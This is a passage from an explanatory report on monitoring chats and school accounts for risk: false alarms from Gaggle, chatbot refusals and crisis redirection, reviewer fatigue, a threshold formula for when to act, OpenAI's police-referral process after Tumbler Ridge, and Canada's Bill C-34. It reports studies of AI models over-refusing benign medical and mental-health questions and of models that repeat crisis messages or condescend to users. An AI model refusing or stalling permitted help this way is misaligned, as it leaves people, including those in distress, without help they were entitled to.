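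That question matters because a monitor that never raised an alarm needs better detection, while a company that ignored alarms needs a better response. To tell which failed, a court would need more than a list of flagged messages, however long. It would also need to know how sensitive the classifier was, how many other users had as many flags, and what the assistant did after each one. A hundred flags would mean little if the classifier flagged every sad song lyric, but a great deal if almost no other user had more than two.

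## What acting too soon does to benign users

A benign user whom a monitor flags may lose help they needed, be accused, or have private facts passed to parents, schools or the police. They may also stop confiding. Lost help is the easiest harm to measure, because anyone can count an assistant's refusals. Reporters have documented accusations and disclosures, mostly in American schools. The claim that people stop confiding rests on argument and a few interviews.

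### Pupils flagged by school software

Thousands of US school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the evidence comes from districts that keep their own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health".

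If a third of Gaggle's alerts were worth looking at, it did far better than the 2% estimated for a grooming monitor on a large platform. But an alert can be worth looking at without being serious, and the software flags many children. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, found that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one district within a year, about 10% of its enrolment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four. A pupil there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may write more about dark subjects, but these figures can't rule out that more of them were in distress.

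The worst documented harms came from how adults responded to alerts. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message in a school chat. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. According to her family, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The earlier messages would have explained the joke, but a state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately.

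In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations of children for mental health evaluations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in danger, but the published figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had not used the product as intended, to find early warning signs and intervene before a problem reaches the police. Lightspeed's chief of staff said its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Lawrence officials said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and that they had adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. A counsellor in the district with 2,200 flagged pupils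 said even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not have known.

Studies offer less support for school monitoring software. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, cites a 2023 RAND Corporation study that found little evidence that the software prevents youth suicide. It may still work, but this is hard to measure because suicides are rare and a school can't observe one that was prevented. Jackson also reports that 29% to 30% of LGBTQ students in monitored schools said the software had outed them. This is the only figure here for how often monitoring exposes private facts, and it depends on students knowing how the information got out.

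In 2025, a group of Lawrence students sued the school district over what they call "drag-net searches" of students' expression, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. District leaders declined to comment.

### Help that assistants withhold

TurnGate blocked about one in six benign dialogues that resembled harmful ones. AI assistants' false refusal rates vary even more by model and subject.

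Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave eight sets of medical questions to Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, and to two older Claude models and GPT-5. Fable 5 refused 17% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts, and 99.4% of requests to suggest diagnoses for rare-disease cases. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text-only set. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since 83% of the licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong were answered correctly by all three other models.

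In a set of specialist exam questions, 87% of Fable 5's refusals contained no text, which suggests that a filter blocked the request before the model began to answer. Anthropic's documentation describes passing such requests to an older model, but this did not happen for any of the 1,945 refusals in the study, so a doctor using the model in the same way would have received no answer.

Models rarely refused to discuss mental health in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). Fable 5 refused three of 610 conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and no other model refused any. Most of Opus 5's refusals were to questions about psychiatric medication and requests from people writing as clinicians, who have good reason to ask.

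Expressing distress can also make a refusal more likely. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests from safety tests. The share of benign requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% with Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2% to 21.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the model offered reassurance and ignored the question. Both models are small, and many requests came from collections designed to provoke false refusals, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. But the increase with Qwen3-8B is large, and it affects people who may need the answer urgently.

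A wrongly refused user can try to explain the request. *Useless but Safe?* measured how much this helps, using 398 requests that look harmful but have a benign purpose. For each request, the researchers listed the pieces of information the user needed, about 18 on average, and counted how many the model supplied. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Several turns, purpose never explained | Several turns, purpose explained |
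|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 43% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 49% | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 15% | 53% |

Suspicion only partly explains the low scores for first replies, since even a model that complies rarely covers everything in one reply. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of how much the misreading lowers scores. For GPT-5.4 it was 32 percentage points, and an explanation later in the conversation recovered all of it. Arguing with the refusal or rephrasing the request helped much less.

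Conversations with models that refused firmly at first eventually became about as harmful as those with less cautious models. However, the users in these conversations were simulated and always stayed to explain themselves. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation stalls and the user escalates or stops replying.

### Redirected conversations and crisis messages

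In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sends some ChatGPT messages to a different model, regardless of which model the user chose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch is temporary, and users can find out which model is active by asking. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented the system as a safeguard for acute distress, a much narrower trigger.

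Many users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers could not turn the system off, and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". A user in the Reddit comments collected for *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) objected that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had held safely for months.

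It is hard to tell how widespread this anger was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, the model many of these users preferred. The posts discuss safety interventions, but the campaign was also about OpenAI's decision to retire the model, so the number of posts doesn't measure opposition to the switching.

Users often said that newer OpenAI models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by scoring 2,100 replies from three generations of the models in emotionally difficult conversations. Empathy stayed the same, but the balance between caution and engagement changed. Users may therefore have experienced caution as coldness, although the study did not measure their reactions.

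For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated the psychological impact of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Short-term impact averaged 3.49, slightly on the harmful side of neutral, and long-term impact averaged 4.07. These ratings are weak evidence of actual harm, because participants were judging written scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves.

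The interviews give more vivid examples of this humiliation. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had said. Another user said their first refusal made them feel ashamed. But a third, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and later decided that it had been right.

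A crisis message can also be the wrong response when the distress is real but expected. In prolonged exposure therapy, a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory and must stay with the fear for the treatment to work. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models sometimes interrupted the exercise with calming techniques or crisis resources. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of the models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. Language models scored the replies, and no patients took part.

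It is also unclear whether repeating a crisis message helps someone who is at risk. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. The chatbot's first reply recommended such help in 99.7% of conversations. After the user declined, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply but urged outside help in only 2.6%. Of all the replies that urged outside help, 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which approach best gets people to seek help.

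None of these studies followed distressed people to find out whether a refusal, a switch of model or a crisis message left them better or worse off.

### Whether people stop confiding

Critics plausibly argue that monitoring teaches people to hide their distress. An opinion piece on News From The States raises the possibility that monitored pupils will learn to keep their emotions to themselves instead of telling a trusted adult. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage done when a chatbot suddenly withdraws from someone in distress, and argues that this could increase the risk of physical harm. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors worked for Microsoft, calls chatbots' refusal to engage with users in crisis a missed opportunity. None of these three sources measures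 how many people stop confiding.

People's reasons for confiding in a chatbot offer some indirect evidence. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had used one during a mental health crisis. A third did so because they feared other people's judgment, and a similar share had no professional or friend available at the time. Over half had never tried a helpline. For these people, an assistant that seems to judge them or report on them would lose much of its appeal, and a referral to a helpline may not replace it. But the survey included only people who had used a chatbot, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, so it can't show how many others had stopped using one.

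Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how often people disclose suicidal thoughts before and after monitoring begins. But a fall in disclosures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that people were hiding their thoughts or that fewer people had them.

### Whose messages are misread

The best evidence on how errors differ between users is about language. *HealMed* (2026) compared refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Newer models almost never refused in any language (0.06% overall for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash), so this gap seems to have nearly closed.

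Safeguards can also fail to stop attacks. Suhas and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on AI models succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the attacker mixed languages. A monitor that understands a language poorly may therefore block more harmless users and miss more harmful ones.

Evidence about disability and religion is anecdotal. A disabled woman told Tang and colleagues that suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature were "ableism" and could cause her more distress. When another user asked about prayer rituals, the assistant replied that it could not break curses. Jackson mentions a school monitor that flagged Bible verses because they contained the word "naked". These cases show how a monitor can misread particular groups, but not whether it misreads them more often than it misreads other users.

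Comparisons between groups need to control for wording. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave older models different personas and found that false refusals also depended on how the prompt was phrased. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time on a task that involved judging offensive text when the prompt did not insist on an answer. A study of dialect would have the same problem, because dialects differ in wording by definition. None of the studies here reports false alarms by dialect or compares how often monitors misread teenagers and adults.

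### When most alarms are false

Companies and schools often rely on human reviewers to catch a monitor's mistakes. But reviewers tend to pay less attention when most of the alarms they see are false, a problem called alert fatigue. They may skim the transcript, close the case from habit, or leave it in the queue.

Some of this is sound reasoning rather than tiredness. Suppose an alarm flags an ambiguous transcript that a risky user is five times as likely as a benign one to produce. The probability that the alarm is real is about 63% if a quarter of all alarms are real, but only about 9% if 2% are. A sensible reviewer might investigate the transcript in the first case and close the same transcript in the second.

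False alarms can cause a system to miss real cases, because reviewers may recognise fewer of them in a long queue. In a hypothetical example, two monitors read the same traffic, which contains 1,000 risky conversations. The more sensitive monitor flags 900 of them, but only 2% of its alarms are correct, so reviewers must read 45,000 alarms. The other monitor flags 800, and 25% of its alarms are correct, so reviewers must read 3,200. If reviewers recognise 60% of the real cases in the long queue and 95% in the short one, they act on 540 risky conversations with the sensitive monitor and 760 with the other. The sensitive monitor is better only if its reviewers recognise more than 84% of the real cases in their queue.

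No one knows how much reviewers' accuracy falls in this kind of monitoring, but there is evidence that the workload changes what organisations do. For example, the audit of the chatbot Ash adopted stricter criteria because its clinicians could not keep up.

Reviewers can also trust an alarm too much. In November 2026, four teenagers sued after armed police handcuffed them outside a Maryland high school because a gun-detection system had mistaken a bag of crisps for a weapon. The system, made by Omnilert, analyses camera images rather than text. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the system's confidence was 90%, and the company's human reviewers looked at the image and still forwarded the alert. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers, says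 that officials then cancelled the alert but that this did not stop the police. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, two human checks failed to protect the teenagers, the second even though officials had recognised the mistake.

### A brief interruption against a death

The case for acting early is that most interruptions are trivial, while some of the harms they might prevent are serious. OpenAI introduced its switching system after ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions and a family had sued over a teenager's suicide, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI judged the replies by its own standard, but a reduction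 that large could matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have received such replies. A Lawrence school board member made the same argument about Gaggle, saying that sometimes you have to look at "the trade for the greater good".

The mildest responses can be worthwhile even when most of the people who see them are not at risk. Suppose that a helpline banner takes ten seconds to read, that 2% of the people who see it are at risk, and that it saves one life for every 10,000 at-risk people who see it. Saving one life would then take 500,000 banners, and people would spend a total of about 58 days reading them, which few would object to.

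But the calculation assumes that the banner does no harm to the people at risk. If it led two of the same 10,000 to stop talking to anyone and die as a result, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it barely bothered everyone else. The benefit and the harm in this example are both invented, and the real effects would be very hard to measure because they are so rare. The decision to show the banner therefore depends largely on a judgement about whether people at risk will find it helpful or feel rejected by it.

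The argument also applies only if the interruption is brief. A night in a cell, an involuntary hospital stay or a disclosure to a hostile parent is far more harmful than ten lost seconds, so a school that accepts false alarms because they are harmless has to make sure its response keeps them harmless.

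## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

How early a monitor should act depends on what it will do. The evidence that justifies showing someone a helpline number is far too weak to justify sending the police to their home.

### When an action is worth taking

Let p be the probability that the risk is real. Suppose that acting gains B if the risk is real and costs C if it is not, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

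p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is above zero when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a support message has a B of 20 and a C of 1, it is worth showing once p exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If a report to someone outside the company has a B of 100 and a C of 50, the threshold is 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%. The report's threshold is higher because a correct report does five times as much good as a correct message, but a mistaken one does 50 times as much harm.

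The table applies these values to the earlier example of accumulating evidence, in which 1 user in 1,000 is risky and each turn has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Turns read | Probability of risk | Expected gain from a support message | Expected gain from a report |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.6% | −0.4 | −46.1 |
| 4 | 7.5% | +0.6 | −38.8 |
| 5 | 19.6% | +3.1 | −20.7 |
| 6 | 42.2% | +7.9 | +13.3 |

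The message becomes worthwhile at turn 4 and the report at turn 6. If the later turns partly repeat the first and have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, these points move to turns 8 and 14. When evidence builds slowly, a monitor spends longer between the two thresholds, so it is more important for the company to have mild responses available.

All four values are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. But the formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values that a threshold implies. At a probability of 33%, two out of three reports would be about harmless people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is giving C a higher value. A company that reports only when it is 90% sure is treating the harm of a mistaken report as nine times the benefit of a correct one.

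The formula compares each action only with doing nothing, but by turn 6 the support message is also worthwhile. If the company can take only one of the two actions, reporting must also be better than sending the message, which raises the threshold for reporting from 33% to 38%.

### From a question to a police report

The table lists eight responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | Can the company undo it? | Does it yield more evidence? |
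|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | Yes, at the cost of a turn | Yes, though the user can lie |
| Answer at a general level | Yes, by adding detail later | Yes, if the user asks for more |
| Show support resources | Mostly, though the user may feel judged | Sometimes, from the user's reaction |
| Withhold one reply | Yes, if the user can explain and ask again | Yes, unless the user leaves |
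| Send the conversation to a human reviewer | No, because the reviewer has read it | A second judgement, but no new messages |
| Suspend the account | Partly, on appeal | No, it ends the conversation |
| Tell a parent or chosen contact | No | Possibly, from what that person knows |
| Tell the police | No | Possibly, from records and an investigation |

A clarifying question can be worth asking just for the information in the answer. Suppose the assistant asks what the user is worried about at turn 4, when the probability of risk is 7.5%, and that 90% of benign users and 45% of risky ones give a reassuring answer. A reassuring answer lowers the probability to 3.9%, below the threshold for a support message. Any other answer raises it to 31%, just short of the threshold for a report. If risky users lied well enough to give reassuring answers as often as benign users, the answer would not change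 the probability.

A user's response to a general answer can also provide evidence. In the invented conversation about tracking tags, the answer would probably satisfy Dana, while Chris might then ask how to make a warning fail.

Support resources and withheld replies suit different risks. A helpline may help Dana or a suicidal user, but it does nothing to stop Chris, so B is close to zero in his case. Withholding a reply might stop him. A company therefore shouldn't work through the table one row at a time. For example, a clarifying question only wastes time if a user describes an attack planned for that afternoon.

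Human review can do a lot to separate risky users from harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. At turn 5, upholding an alarm would raise the probability that it is real from about 20% to 69%, and dismissing it would lower the probability to under 3%. These rates are optimistic, because the reviewer reads the same messages as the monitor and may make the same mistakes. Review also intrudes on the user's privacy, because a stranger reads a private conversation without the user seeing it happen.

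An appeal process can lower the probability of harmful intent needed to justify suspending an account. If a correct suspension does 20 units of good and a mistaken one does 10 units of harm, that threshold is 33%. If a quick appeal reduces the harm to 2 units, the threshold falls to 9%. The lower threshold applies only if wrongly suspended users appeal and get their accounts back. Suspension also stops the company from seeing what the user writes next, and the user can open a new account or switch to another service.

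A company can't take back what it tells a parent or the police. But a parent or the police may know things the company doesn't, so even a report based on fairly weak evidence can be useful if whoever receives it checks the facts before doing anything drastic.

### How OpenAI decides whom to tell

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April 2026. Automated systems flag accounts and conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. Banned users can appeal. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

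That standard doesn't specify a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is closer to 33% or 90%. It is slightly firmer than OpenAI's August 2025 rule, in which the company said only that it "may" refer imminent threats.

OpenAI handles self-harm differently. It directs users to crisis services and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. It may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations. "Possible signs" is a much lower standard than "imminent and credible", which makes sense if a message to a parent usually does less harm than a police visit, but less so when the parent is hostile or is the cause of the distress.

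In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults that the company has since introduced. It notifies a person the user has chosen in advance. Because the user has agreed to notifications and chosen who receives them, a mistaken one should do less harm than one sent to somebody the company chose, so weaker evidence can justify sending one.

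The April rules mention notifying the police only about harm to others. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it may be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

Governments can also request user data in an emergency. OpenAI may release it without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. That number doesn't measure how often the company contacted the police on its own initiative.

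### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Leadership decided against contacting them. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

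In her letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack, O'Leary wrote that the threshold for referring a user to the police was still an imminent and credible risk, but that OpenAI had loosened the criteria for meeting it. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

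O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria "several months ago", which suggests some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date. The date matters because a looser rule helps with older cases only if someone reviews them again.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the minister, Evan Solomon, had asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said that Altman had agreed. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson described other changes but did not specifically confirm the reassessment.

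In September 2026 the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The suit alleges that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

A referral would have reached police who knew things OpenAI could not see. They had visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had seized guns and later returned them. A report about violent conversations might have meant much more to them than it did to OpenAI's reviewers, or it might have led to one more visit that changed nothing. US prosecutors allege that the attacker began discussing preparations with a man in Washington state in November 2025, five months after the ban, so an investigation in June might have found no such plan.

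### Why one missed case can't set the threshold

A rule that required OpenAI to report this account would also cover every other account that looked equally worrying, and the public doesn't know how many there were. The case for reporting it is therefore less obvious than it seems after the attack.

Suppose there were 20 such accounts and one user went on to kill. Reporting all 20 would be worthwhile if a correct report did more than 19 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm, which is easy to accept when lives are at stake. With 2,000 accounts, the ratio would have to exceed 1,999. That might still be acceptable if a mistaken report led only to a short, polite visit. But if the police could prevent only one attack in ten, preventing an attack would have to do almost 20,000 times as much good as a mistaken report did harm, and some of the visits could go badly wrong.

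A known miss also provides no evidence about the attacks that the current threshold has prevented or the harmless people it has spared. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, accepts that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight. But in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that people should judge OpenAI on its process and whether it followed that process.

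However, a company can follow a bad process faithfully. Not referring the account is some evidence that OpenAI's process was bad, since several people who read the conversations reportedly disagreed with the decision at the time. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is weaker evidence that the new process is better, because the company already knew what had happened. A fairer test would mix the June account with others from the same period and give them to reviewers who did not know which one it was.

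The reassessment Solomon requested could supply much of the missing information. If OpenAI published how many more accounts from the past year it would refer under the new criteria, outsiders could estimate how many people the looser rule affects for each attacker it might catch.

### What the law requires

Canada and the United States already require online services to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. This duty is easier to apply than a duty to report future violence would be, because the material itself is illegal and companies don't have to predict what the user will do.

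The Canadian government's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced in June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't require the risk to be imminent, so it could cover far more conversations than OpenAI's rule does, though the commission could choose narrower circumstances.

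These would be guidelines, not a duty to report. Chatbot companies would have to publish a safety plan with any criteria they use for contacting the police. They would also have to tell the commission how often they contacted the police, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances, but the public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* suggests that the public could then judge what the obligation to report should be.

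The bill is stricter about crises. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, but they could hardly meet this duty without a monitor. The chatbot would also have to interrupt in the same way for a passing thought of suicide as for a detailed plan. Some users who mention only a passing thought may feel rejected, although the bill doesn't stop the chatbot from resuming the conversation afterwards.

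The bill would do little about grooming in private chats, because its duties for social media and other online services exclude private messaging. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has said he is interested in extending it to gaming platforms like Roblox, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general also wants a change to the criminal law and has asked the federal government to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

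### Who should set the threshold

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that other industries that manage serious public risks don't choose their own reporting thresholds. Banks, for example, have a legal duty to flag transactions linked to money laundering. An AI company that sets its own threshold has reasons to set it high, since referrals cost money and may drive users away. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

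Critics of lower thresholds worry about what companies would have to do to meet them. Geist warns that users could face police investigations over what they write in private, and that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and online documents, which also pass through technology companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy supports regulating chatbots, but argues that mandatory reporting would require surveillance on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also regards reporting as a last resort that starts only once harm is imminent, and would rely more on safer design.

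*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in The Epoch Times, argues that a company has good reason to be overcautious if its duties are unclear and the penalty can reach 3% of its global revenue. A company that can be fined for a miss but never for a false alarm will set its threshold too low, even if the law doesn't require it to.

OpenAI already scans ChatGPT conversations and lets employees read some of them, so part of the privacy loss occurs whatever the reporting threshold is. Lowering the threshold would mainly increase how much OpenAI discloses, but it could also make people less willing to confide, even if the monitor never flags them. Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many people were furious when OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police.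 The formula for a single user omits this reluctance to confide, because it comes from the policy as a whole and doesn't depend on how likely that user is to be dangerous.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Geist wants companies to disclose their criteria and publish yearly totals of their reports, and he would accept uniform standards if the companies' own proved too strict. This is close to what Bill C-34 proposes and would also give CIPPIC some of the outside control it wants.

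AI companies could also send reports about violence to a specialised agency. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, where analysts can combine them with other information before involving the police, and NCMEC does something similar for reports of child exploitation. With such an agency, a mistaken report would be less likely to bring armed officers to somebody's home. If this cut C from 50 to 10 in the earlier example, the threshold for a report would fall from 33% to 9%. But the agency would hold sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong, which would give the privacy critics a new reason to object.
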